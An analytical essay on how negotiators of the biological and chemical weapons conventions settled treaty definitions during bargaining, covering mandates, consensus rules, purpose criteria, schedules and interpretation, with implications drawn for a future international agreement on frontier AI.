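# How arms control negotiations settled their key terms, and what this implies for agreements on frontier AI

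## What does it mean to settle a treaty's terms during bargaining?

Arms control is cooperation between potential adversaries to limit, reduce or ban weapons. According to *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025), scholars usually say it aims to make war less likely, to make it less violent if it comes, and to lower the cost of preparing for it. It usually results in a treaty, and every such treaty must define what it covers. A government that accepts a ban on mines, for example, wants to know which devices in its depots count as mines.

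This old problem also arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. People who propose an international agreement on such systems disagree about where the frontier begins and what would count as superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. One reply is that arms control negotiators have often settled their terms as they bargained. Whether they did is a historical question, and asking it precisely requires some vocabulary.

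### The stages of a treaty

Talks usually begin with a mandate. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes it as the authority given to negotiators, which may include the purpose of the talks and their terms of reference. Governments fight over the wording of mandates because it limits what the talks can produce.

A recent case is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In November 2026, many members wanted to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that can pick and attack targets without further human input). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".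 The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left the instrument's legal status unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Delegations then amend a shared draft, called the negotiating text. They put disputed words in square brackets and remove the brackets as disputes end. Even the most basic terms can be bracketed. The draft for the 2015 Paris climate conference bracketed "emissions reductions" in its article on definitions, according to 6 Pump Court's *It's all in the brackets*. Diplomats call the draft a rolling text when the chair updates it after each round. States can discuss a rolling text before they have a mandate to negotiate. The advocacy group Article 36 (2025) noted that the chair of the autonomous weapons talks had organised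 discussion around one, although states had no mandate to negotiate a legal instrument.

Negotiating a draft from top to bottom seldom works. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, the president asked for comments in sequence, and after two full sessions delegations still hadn't finished the preamble. Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Clock Ticks Down* that each government cares deeply about a few issues and less about others, so governments reach agreement by trading concessions across the whole text. Bennett (2025), drawing on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, adds in *Evolution of Treaties* that states sometimes withhold agreement on one provision to win a concession on another. A definition that looks settled early on can therefore be reopened later because a state needs it for another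 trade.

A final conference then adopts the text, which fixes its wording. Sometimes the argument over substance has ended by then. The conference on a nuclear weapons ban adopted its treaty on 7 July 2017. Shortly before the adoption, its president let delegations raise technicalities but not reopen substance, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2017). In the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, Bennett reports that states argued until the end about which types of nuclear test to ban.

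States normally sign the treaty next, but for most arms control treaties, signing does not yet bind them to the full text. Under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets rules for making and interpreting treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state usually gives full consent by ratifying the treaty through its own legislative procedures. A multilateral treaty customarily enters into force once a specified number of states have ratified it (Tulliu and Schmalberger, *Coming to Terms with Security*, 2003).

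After that, the parties interpret the treaty, often hold review conferences, and may amend it. Fixing a definition by amendment is awkward because, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it. Two versions of the same term can then be in force at once.

### Consensus and voting

Consensus means that no state formally objects. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) points out that a government can join a consensus and still have reservations about parts of the text. Under majority rule, a treaty can be adopted even if some states object. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

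Disarmament bodies mostly prefer to decide by consensus, but several well-known treaties exist because their supporters avoided the need for it. The Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus in Geneva, negotiated the test ban treaty but did not adopt it. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly in 1996, which adopted it although India voted against it. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly then adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The draft rules for the 1997 Oslo conference on landmines allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The nuclear weapons ban of 2017 passed by 122 votes to 1, though none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT had taken part in the negotiations.

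Whether negotiators decide by consensus or by vote strongly affects a treaty's definitions. Under consensus, a state that wants to keep one of its weapons can hold up the text until the wording excludes that weapon or is vague enough for everyone to accept. Under a vote, the majority can insist on a strict definition, but the state that owns the weapons can stay away. Ebo and Prizeman make the related point that measures on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states concerned, or few of those states are likely to join.

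### Aims, characterizations and definitions

People who complain that a negotiation "has no definition" can mean quite different things. They may mean that the parties share an aim and little else. In 2018 governments broadly agreed that humans should stay involved in the use of weapons, but *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots* (Liivoja, 2018) found that they deeply disagreed about what that involvement meant.

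A working characterization is a provisional description that lets talks proceed without binding anyone to it as the final definition. Its main use is to stop delegates talking past one another. As the analyst Paul Scharre put it in Discover's *Forget Bans*, one person may picture a Roomba with a gun on it and another the Terminator.

An operative definition is the treaty wording that decides which objects or activities the obligations cover. Because it has legal consequences, governments are much more cautious about it than about a working definition. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported requests for both kinds at a CCW meeting. Ireland called for a working definition, while Argentina and Mexico wanted a definition that could lead towards a prohibition. Israel thought it too difficult to define the weapons at that point. A delegation could have agreed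 to Ireland's request without conceding anything to Argentina and Mexico.

### When a term can be settled

There are five possible answers to the question of when the parties settled an operative definition, and the last is that they never did:

1. Before talks. Governments carry wording over from an older treaty, or work it out at home in advance. Ebo and Prizeman describe how diplomats reuse "agreed language" from earlier consensus texts without negotiating it again.
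2. In the mandate. The instructions for the talks may name their object precisely, or leave it as open as the CCW's "instrument" of November 2026.
3. At the table. The Arms Trade Treaty began with a 2006 resolution that only set out to explore the idea, and the states championing it bartered over its scope later, according to Bennett.
4. After signature. The parties agree on how to read a term, or their practice gradually establishes a reading.
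5. Never. The rules for NPT review conferences allow a vote on substance once all efforts to reach consensus have failed. No rule defines when that point arrives, and the presiding officer has to judge.

A term can be only partly settled during bargaining. Negotiators may inherit a phrase, narrow its meaning during the talks and go on arguing for decades about what they left open.

### Five ways to draft a definition

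The form of a definition affects how well anyone can check compliance. Tulliu and Schmalberger divide verification into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and determining whether a party has complied. The form of a definition can make either the monitoring or the determination the hardest part.

| Drafting form | Example | Easier to verify | Harder to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
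| List or schedule, which names particular items | The schedules of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Whether a sample matches a name on the list | Whether an unlisted item does the same job |
| Technical threshold, a measurable limit | Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range of 150 km or more, which the UN Security Council ordered destroyed in 1991 | Whether a measured value passes the limit | Whether an owner could quickly push an item just below the limit over it |
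| Purpose criterion, which turns on what an item is intended for | The CCW protocol on laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness | Items with no plausible other use | Intent, where the same item also has a lawful use |
| Effects criterion, which turns on the harm an item causes | The CCW protocol on weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | Injuries and test results, after the fact | Harm that nobody has yet observed, or that depends on how people use the item |
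| Exclusion clause, which removes items from a broad definition | The cluster munitions treaty, which leaves out some weapons by the number, weight and self-destruction of their bomblets | Features that an inspector can count or weigh | Whether a safety feature works reliably in the field |

Lists and thresholds give inspectors something definite to look for, but they become less effective over time because a chemist can make a new compound and an engineer can build to just under a limit. A purpose criterion covers inventions that nobody foresaw, but it requires an argument about intent each time. Drafters therefore often combine these forms. Tulliu and Schmalberger note that there is no general agreement on what "effective" verification means, so how much checking is enough remains a political choice. A party that insists on detecting every deviation will need far more intrusive inspections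 than one that worries only about violations large enough to threaten it.

### How international law reads an undefined term

Every treaty needs interpretation, however it is drafted. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012), a legal commentary, starts from the premise that no drafter can write a text that never raises doubts about its scope. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, readers interpret an undefined term in good faith, giving it its ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, unless the parties intended a special meaning.

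Context, in the technical sense used here, covers the treaty's preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. Such agreements include agreed statements, which the parties record alongside a treaty to fix how a term is to be read. A unilateral statement, in which one party declares its own reading, counts as context only if the other parties accept it as related to the treaty. The reader must also take account of later agreements about interpretation, and of later practice that establishes what the parties agree a term means.

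Under Article 32, a reader may then use the drafting history to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Drafts can thus matter long after adoption, because the phrases negotiators struck out are evidence about what the final wording means.

So an undefined term still has some legal content, but how much depends on the word. Ordinary meaning helps more with "missile" than with a term that specialists coined recently and still use in different ways.

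### The claim and what would count against it

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that governments have started arms control talks before without first defining the weapon precisely. Their example is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose negotiators settled exactly which properties would make a weapon illegal only later in the process. Liivoja accepts this history but doubts that it applies to autonomous weapons. Everyone knew roughly what a cluster munition was, a large bomb that scatters small unguided bomblets, and it was clear that technical criteria could distinguish one type from another. With autonomous weapons, it was unclear even which criteria to use.

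Bennett's interviews cast doubt on the claim itself. According to them, people had usually worked on a treaty, including its technical definitions, for years or decades before official negotiations began. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the most specific examples, such as the thirty years of preparation for the chemical weapons treaty, concern verification and not definitions. Still, the interviews are reason enough not to accept the claim without checking it.

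The testable claim is that negotiators of the main arms control agreements began talks without an operative definition and settled one during them. Drafts whose scope changed between the first version and the last would support it, especially where the record shows who conceded and what they got in return. The claim would be weaker wherever the final wording repeats an older treaty, or wherever a mandate or a government's prepared draft had already fixed the term. A treaty signed with the term still undefined would also count against it. A study of finished treaties would miss talks that stalled for lack of a definition, and Bennett chose ten treaties partly for their ratifications and rates of compliance.

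## Why does the biological weapons ban not define a biological weapon?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to prohibit an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It does not define a biological weapon or list banned germs. Under Article I, whether a government may keep a stock of bacteria depends mainly on what it needs the stock for. Britain put that test into its 1969 draft, before other governments had a text to negotiate over. The negotiations then changed much of the text around it.

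### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war and, at Poland's suggestion, the use of bacteriological methods of warfare. It did not ban making or storing such weapons, and some parties reserved a right to retaliate in kind. For the next forty years, diplomats mostly dealt with chemical and biological weapons together.

In July 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. Its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, argued that going beyond the Geneva Protocol looked harder for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and that international opinion on chemical weapons was less clear. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, reproduces this reasoning and the draft convention that Mulley presented in Geneva on 10 July 1969.

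Many governments were unconvinced by the idea of a treaty on biological weapons alone. The American delegation said it was "not clear in our own minds" about it, and the Soviet bloc wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet bloc gave way on 30 March 1971, when it submitted its own draft on biological weapons only. Press reports quoted in CBW Events' *March 2021 selections* (2021) linked the timing to a Communist Party congress that opened in Moscow the same day, but this is thin evidence of a motive. In return, supporters of a joint treaty got a commitment in the convention that its parties would keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Separating the two was a decision about scope, and it let the negotiators put off chemical weapons, the harder subject.

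### What changed from draft to draft

Britain revised its text twice, and CBW Events' *August 2025 selections* (2025) sets the second revision, from August 1970, beside the original. A year after that revision, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, which are printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*.

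| Text | What it covers | Which stocks are illegal | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft, July 1969 | Agents causing death or disease "by infection or infestation" | Those with "no independent peaceful justification for prophylactic or other purposes" | Banned |
| British revision, August 1970 | Agents or toxins causing "death, damage or disease" | Those with "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | Banned, where earlier treaties had not already done so |
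| Soviet-bloc draft, March 1971, as its sponsor summarised it | Agents or toxins | Those "not designed for peaceful purposes" | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| US and Soviet drafts, August 1971 | Agents or toxins | Those with "no justification for prophylactic or other peaceful purposes" | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Convention, 1972 | Agents, or toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" | Those with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Absent from Article I, but the ban on holding weapons applies "never in any circumstances" |

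Toxins are the clearest case of a term that negotiators settled during the talks. They are poisons that living things produce, such as snake venom. They can kill people but cannot infect them, so the 1969 wording did not cover toxins. Sweden proposed adding them in April 1970, Italy agreed, and the United States submitted an amendment on 30 June. Britain accepted it in July, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Germ Warfare Britain Accepts U.S. Amendment*. The revised draft dropped the reference to infection. The final text also covers toxins that chemists make without using an organism.

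The phrase about justification, the central test in Article I, came from Britain. Britain reworded it in 1970 so that disease prevention became one example of a peaceful purpose. The Soviet wording of March 1971 would have shifted the test towards what the owner had designed the stock for. Under the British phrase, an outsider can at least compare the stock with the owner's stated needs. The superpowers' drafts of August 1971 used the British phrase word for word. Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, reports that a British minister told Parliament in November that the agreed draft covered much the same ground as Britain's but stemmed directly from the Soviet redraft. That may be right about the draft as a whole, but not about the test in Article I.

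The negotiators added the word "protective" last. It appears in neither superpower draft of 5 August 1971, and the UN disarmament office, UNODA, dates the end of the negotiations to 28 September. In an introductory note to the convention on the United Nations' legal website, the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) suggests that "prophylactic" and "protective" together cover vaccines and antidotes as well as protective clothing and filters. The added word gave defence programmes a stronger legal basis, but it also made violations harder to prove, because a laboratory that tests defences against a germ may need to keep the germ.

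Britain wanted the convention to ban the use of biological weapons explicitly. Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, argued in March 1971 that the Geneva Protocol already banned use and that such a rule belonged in the laws of war. The superpowers left the ban out. On 10 August Britain's ambassador, Henry Hainworth, objected that this kept in force the old reservations allowing retaliation under the Protocol, according to CBW Events' *August 2016 selections* (2016). The final text did not restore Britain's article on use, but it did include "never in any circumstances", a phrase from Britain's 1969 draft. The parties settled the point by interpretation after signature, when review conferences affirmed that any use without a peaceful purpose violates Article I.

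The idea of a peaceful requirement is older than any of these drafts. In 1954 West Germany promised its allies not to manufacture biological weapons, and an annex to that agreement defined them. The definition covered equipment "expressly designed to use, for military purposes" harmful insects, other organisms or their toxic products. It also covered the organisms themselves in suitable amounts, but excluded whatever did not exceed "peaceful civilian requirements". Britain signed the agreement too, and the text is in its foreign ministry's treaty collection (FCDO, 1955). The resemblance does not prove that British officials borrowed from the agreement in 1969, but they had its definition available and did not use it.

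### How the test works

Article I is the standard example of a purpose criterion. Specialists call its version the general purpose criterion, and the later chemical weapons treaty defines its subject the same way (Harvard Sussex Program, *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, 1998).

Suppose two laboratories hold the same strain of the anthrax bacterium. The first is developing a vaccine. It keeps a small frozen stock, grows enough to test whether vaccinated animals survive, and has records showing that the amount matches what the tests require. The second is growing the strain for a weapon. A biologist comparing samples would find no difference, but only the first laboratory's stock is legal.

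If a vaccine laboratory holds a hundred times what its tests consume and cannot explain the surplus, the surplus has no peaceful justification and is illegal, even if nobody has built a bomb. A single vial in a weapons laboratory is also illegal, because no peaceful purpose accounts for it. Quantity is therefore evidence of purpose, and no set number of grams separates legal from illegal.

The second paragraph of Article I covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to spread these agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". This part is easier to apply, because it is hard to give a peaceful explanation for a bomb built to scatter bacteria. But a fermenter that either laboratory could use raises the same question of purpose as the bacteria do.

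### What the drafters left open

The convention does not define an agent, a toxin or a hostile purpose, and it sets no quantities. Tuzmukhamedov points out that even "peaceful purposes" has no definition beyond a few examples.

Several reasons fit the record, though the first two are inferences. First, a definition based on biology could easily have left gaps. In 1970 a group of consultants to the World Health Organization described biological agents as those whose effects depend on multiplying inside the victim. Toxins don't multiply, so that definition would have excluded them in the same year that negotiators were adding them to the ban. Second, the drafters expected biology to advance. Britain warned in the preamble to its draft that scientific knowledge would increase the risk of biological warfare, and a list of germs known in 1969 would have become outdated.

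The third reason is that the convention does not provide for inspections. Inspectors would have needed a definition that told them which organisms and equipment to look for. The British minister George Thomson told Parliament that inspections of biological sites would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states", as Hansard records. Under the convention, states instead take complaints to the UN Security Council, which can judge a particular accusation against a general standard.

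### The attempt to add definitions

This arrangement came under strain in the early 1990s, when revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes renewed interest in verification. In September 1994 the convention's members set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding addition, later called the protocol. Its mandate included "definitions of terms and objective criteria". Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, writes that Russia refused to support any negotiation without this item. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001 and wrote partly to clear the United States of blame for the outcome, so his account of other governments' motives warrants some caution.

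In 1995 Russia proposed definitions for more than a dozen of the convention's terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked sarcastically whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the words meant. Russia was still submitting papers on definitions four years later, including *Article 2, (Definitions) and criteria* (1999).

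By August 1999 the rolling text listed more than thirty terms. Many, such as "facility" and "perimeter", were included because inspectors would need them. The serious dispute was over the terms of Article I and over threshold quantities for particular germs. The *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) gives each side's reasons in footnotes, without naming the governments.

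Supporters argued that a verification system could not work without defined terms and quantities, and that adding them would not change Article I. They also pointed out, correctly, that the mandate expressly mentioned lists of agents and "their threshold quantities".

Opponents replied that redefining Article I terms would amend the convention without following its amendment procedure. They also objected to thresholds, mostly on practical grounds. The amount of a germ a laboratory legitimately needs depends on its work, so no fixed limit would suit every laboratory. Bacteria also reproduce, so a stock below the limit could exceed it within hours. A small stock could still break the convention if its owner meant it for a weapon, and a threshold for defence work might help a government hide an offensive programme.

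The draft contained both lower and upper limits, and this objection is much stronger against the upper ones. A lower limit would only have triggered a declaration. An upper limit would have capped what a facility could hold, and governments could easily have treated anything below the cap as permitted. According to Ward, Russia wanted stocks below its thresholds to count as compliant, which would have replaced the purpose criterion with a numerical limit.

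A definition could also narrow the ban without any numbers. One proposal in the group's April 1999 text limited "hostile purposes" to a state's use of biological weapons against people, animals or plants in another state with which it was not at war. "Armed conflict", a separate phrase in Article I, would still have covered wartime use. But the definition would have excluded an attack by a terrorist group and, it seems, a government's peacetime attack on its own population. Tuzmukhamedov reads the treaty's undefined phrase "hostile purposes" as covering even internal disturbances short of armed conflict.

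Ward suspected that Russia wanted legal cover for a continuing weapons programme. The suspicion was reasonable, since President Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 to offensive work at Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak occurred in 1979, but it remains an inference from Russia's negotiating positions. The narrower point behind the Canadian's question is hard to dispute. The Soviet programme was illegal under any plausible reading of Article I, and a clearer definition would not have stopped it.

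### How much did definitions matter in 2001?

On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text. It defined biological weapons and peaceful purposes by repeating the words of Article I. This gave Russia almost nothing, and Russia objected. On 4 May a group of states including China, Iran and Pakistan released a list of unresolved issues that began with definitions and also included visits to facilities, decisions on investigations, declarations and export controls.

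Some of those disputes were at least as serious. Nine countries, among them China, India, Iran and Mexico, demanded binding rules on exports of biological materials and equipment, and Iran indicated that it would not accept a protocol unless this issue was resolved. Western governments thought such rules would force them to supply countries they suspected of building weapons. Russia and China also wanted to delete the mechanism for investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease. Western states disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they wanted.

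The United States effectively ended the talks on 25 July 2001 by withdrawing its support. *NBC Weapons* (Cole, 2001), a brief news item, lists four American objections: the protocol would not improve verification, would hamper legitimate defence research, would expose companies to industrial espionage and would open loopholes in export controls. None of these objections concerned definitions, and agreeing on a definition of a biological weapon would not have resolved any of them.

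The dispute over definitions was therefore an obstacle, but it did not end the talks in July. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, since the group worked by consensus and Russia could have held out. That is plausible, but the same rule let Iran veto a deal over export controls and China veto one over investigations. Definitions seem to have been a secondary cause of the failure. Russia was their main advocate, while the disputes over exports and inspections involved more governments and more money.

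### Where the talks stand in 2026

The convention's members are trying again through a Working Group, whose recommendations are due at a review conference in 2027. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, but definitions are no longer a separate topic. The decision that created the group left the 1994 mandate formally intact, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), so negotiations under that mandate could in principle resume.

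In August 2026 the group made progress on a body to review scientific developments. Governments still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers, much as they had in 2001, and had five negotiating days left to finish their report, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. On 7 December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

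## How did negotiators define chemical weapons when the same chemicals have peaceful uses?

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Industry makes poisonous chemicals in enormous quantities for ordinary reasons, and the negotiators had to take this into account. Waterworks, for example, disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which the German army used to kill soldiers in 1915.

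The negotiators took the purpose criterion from the biological weapons treaty, so whether a chemical counted as a weapon depended on its intended use. The main formula had been written by 1979, but they argued until June 1992 about borderline cases, especially tear gas, herbicides and weapons that mix their poison in flight.

### From lists of chemicals to a test of purpose

In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks up to the end of 1989, Bernauer (1990) singles out three drafts from the 1970s, including one from the Soviet bloc in 1972 and one from Britain in 1976. The Soviet bloc's draft was modelled on the biological weapons treaty. It covered all chemical weapons but provided for almost no international checks, which most Western governments found unacceptable. Britain's draft provided for inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

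Japan's 1974 draft set the scope of its ban by listing chemicals. One version listed chemicals that the parties would exempt for the time being, and the other listed chemicals that no party could exempt. In both versions, the ban would grow as inspection methods improved.

For a while the superpowers also favoured a partial ban. At their 1974 summit they aimed to start by banning the "most dangerous, lethal means of chemical warfare". Several Western governments doubted that anyone could verify a full ban, because factories handled so many chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Opponents of a partial ban feared that armies would switch to whatever the treaty left out.

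The United States and the Soviet Union settled this question in bilateral talks between 1976 and 1980. In August 1979 they told the Geneva negotiators that they now agreed on a comprehensive ban. The formula under discussion at the time covered toxic chemicals and their ingredients, except those meant for permitted purposes and "of types and in quantities appropriate for these purposes". This wording is very close to the final Article II. The two governments had agreed on the core of the definition five years before the multilateral talks had a shared draft.

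Delegations had considered several other tests. One was toxicity, measured by the dose that kills half of the test animals. This was fairly objective and would have covered poisons not yet invented. But it could miss chemicals that become deadly only when mixed, and negotiators were unsure whether mustard gas would reach the most toxic class. West Germany proposed also scoring each chemical on other military qualities, such as shelf life and whether it survives an explosion. A definition by molecular structure would have covered whole families, including the nerve agents, but not a weapon with a new structure. By 1979 most delegations wanted purpose as the main criterion, with toxicity as a supplement, but the final Article II contains no toxicity thresholds.

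### What stayed in brackets

In April 1984 the United States submitted a full draft convention, and the delegations based the structure of their rolling text on it. Progress after that depended mainly on verification, and in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted long-standing Western demands on this issue. The table compares the definitions in the rolling text of August 1989, which Bernauer reprints, with those in the final convention.

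| Subject | Rolling text, August 1989 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and quantity test | Accepted, with a reservation by one delegation | Kept |
| Toxic chemical | Two rival versions, both in brackets | One version with phrases from each |
| Ingredients of weapons that mix in flight | A long definition in a footnote | A shorter definition in Article II |
| Tear gas and similar irritants | A bracketed clause removing approved ones from the definition | No such clause, but a ban on using them "as a method of warfare" |
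| Police use | "domestic law enforcement purposes", without brackets | "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes" |
| Chemicals that enhance a weapon's effect | A bracketed ban | No separate provision |
| Capacity below which a plant escapes the definition of a weapons factory | Between 1,000 and 2,000 kilograms a year, in brackets | 1 tonne a year |

The reservation in the first row matches China's known position. China wanted the treaty to use the term "chemical warfare agent" because it thought the draft did not properly express the purpose criterion. The treaty did not adopt the term, but negotiators later removed the classes of toxicity that were still in the draft in 1989. This left purpose as the deciding test, which addressed the substance of China's complaint.

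Binary weapons caused a more political dispute. A binary shell holds two less poisonous chemicals that react on the way to the target to form a nerve agent. The Soviet bloc wanted the definition to mention these weapons. The United States, which began producing them in 1987, argued that the general wording already covered them. The American argument was legally reasonable, since a poison that forms inside a shell is still a poison, but the final text does mention binary weapons. It defines their "key component" as the ingredient that does most to determine the product's toxicity and reacts rapidly with the others.

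The 1989 footnote also required that the ingredient have little or no permitted use and that it keep well in storage. Bernauer expected that future binary weapons might use chemicals with a large civilian market, which the condition about permitted use would have excluded. Dropping that condition closed this possible gap.

In June 1991 the Conference on Disarmament (1991) instructed its chemical weapons committee to strive for a final agreement by 1992. The committee's chairman, the German ambassador Adolf von Wagner, reported in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that delegations had agreed on all the outstanding definitions only in the last, very intensive phase. He wrote that the result largely reflected a paper of 4 June 1992 on Article II. That paper, the Conference on Disarmament's *Working paper on article 2, Definitions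 and criteria* (1992), came from a group of developing countries that included China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan. The superpowers had supplied the core of the definition, but other governments shaped its final wording.

### Article II, applied to a tank of chlorine

Suppose a city waterworks keeps forty tonnes of chlorine. Whether the chlorine is a chemical weapon depends on several clauses of Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is included in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*.

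A **toxic chemical** is any chemical whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill people or animals, harm them permanently or incapacitate them temporarily. Chlorine clearly qualifies, but a substance that harms only by burning or exploding does not. The definition applies regardless of where the chemical comes from or how it is made, so it includes natural toxins and poisons that form inside a munition.

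The treaty defines a **precursor** as any reactant that takes part in producing a toxic chemical, at any stage and by any method. Even common salt qualifies, because manufacturers make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water. The definition can be this broad because the treaty bans precursors only when they are intended for a prohibited purpose.

**Intended purpose.** Under Article II, toxic chemicals and precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The legal blog post Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* draws attention to the order of this reasoning: a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless a permitted purpose takes it out of the definition. The biological weapons treaty leaves "peaceful purposes" almost undefined, but here there are four categories:

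- peaceful purposes, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Water treatment is a peaceful purpose. An air force may also keep poisonous rocket fuel under the third category, because it uses the fuel for thrust.

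The category of protection involved a trade between two articles. Sweden wanted to limit the category to protection against an adversary's weapons, because troops planning a gas attack also need masks. It withdrew the proposal while delegations considered banning military preparations to use chemical weapons. Critics thought such a ban would be almost impossible to verify, but Article I now includes it, and Article II does not include Sweden's limit.

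The types and quantities of chemicals the waterworks holds must also fit its purpose, as a laboratory's stock of germs must under the biological weapons treaty. If the waterworks held twenty years' supply of chlorine without an explanation, or kept some in cylinders that fitted none of its equipment, an inspector would have grounds to doubt its stated purpose.

**Munitions and equipment.** Suppose an army takes ten of the cylinders and adds fins and a bursting charge, so that helicopters can drop them on a town. The chlorine is now a chemical weapon, even before anyone drops it, because its intended purpose has changed. Each converted cylinder is also a chemical weapon, because the army has "specifically designed" it to cause harm through the chlorine's toxicity. A release rack built for these cylinders would count as well.

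These parts count as chemical weapons "together or separately", so the army cannot avoid the ban by storing the casings in one depot and the chlorine in another. An ordinary bomb that happens to burst the waterworks' tank is not a chemical munition, because nobody designed it to poison people.

This case resembles a real one. In 2021, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the treaty, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

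### Why the schedules do not limit the ban

The treaty's three schedules list the chemicals that need routine declarations and checks, though people often mistake them for a list of banned chemicals. They do not cover everything that might poison someone, because no inspectorate could monitor every such substance. Chlorine, for example, is not in any of the schedules.

In the mid-1980s, Sweden proposed the basic scheme of grouping chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 contains other chemicals that pose a significant risk, including ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes on a large scale, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

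Over successive drafts, the negotiators made it clearer that the schedules identified chemicals for verification and did not define which chemicals were toxic. A bracketed sentence in the 1989 text read, "For the purpose of this Convention toxic chemicals are listed in Schedules". A government could have used that sentence to argue that an unlisted chemical was not a toxic chemical. In June 1992 the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) referred instead to chemicals "identified for monitoring". The final text refers to chemicals identified "for the application of verification measures".

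The US Senate committee that examined the treaty read it the same way, describing the definition in *Senate Executive Report 104-33* as deliberately broad enough to cover "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals".

The schedules still have some legal effect beyond inspections. Parties may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small amounts and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, so a factory could not use sarin as an industrial solvent. A listed chemical also cannot be a riot control agent, whatever its effects. Both rules add restrictions on listed chemicals, but unlisted chemicals are still illegal as weapons.

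### Tear gas and herbicides

The dispute over riot control agents was much older than the rolling text. In 1930 Britain asked whether the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered tear gas. The English version banned "other gases", while the French version could be read as banning only similar gases. The disagreement became acute during the Vietnam War, when American forces used tear gas against tunnels and bunkers and sprayed herbicides to strip forest cover and destroy crops. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to adopt a definition of chemical weapons broad enough to cover both tear gas and herbicides. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

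American policy later narrowed. Under an order President Ford issued in 1975, American forces need advance presidential approval to use tear gas or herbicides in war (Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’* (2020) reprints the relevant section). The permitted uses included rescue missions, controlling riots in prisoner-of-war camps and clearing plants around bases.

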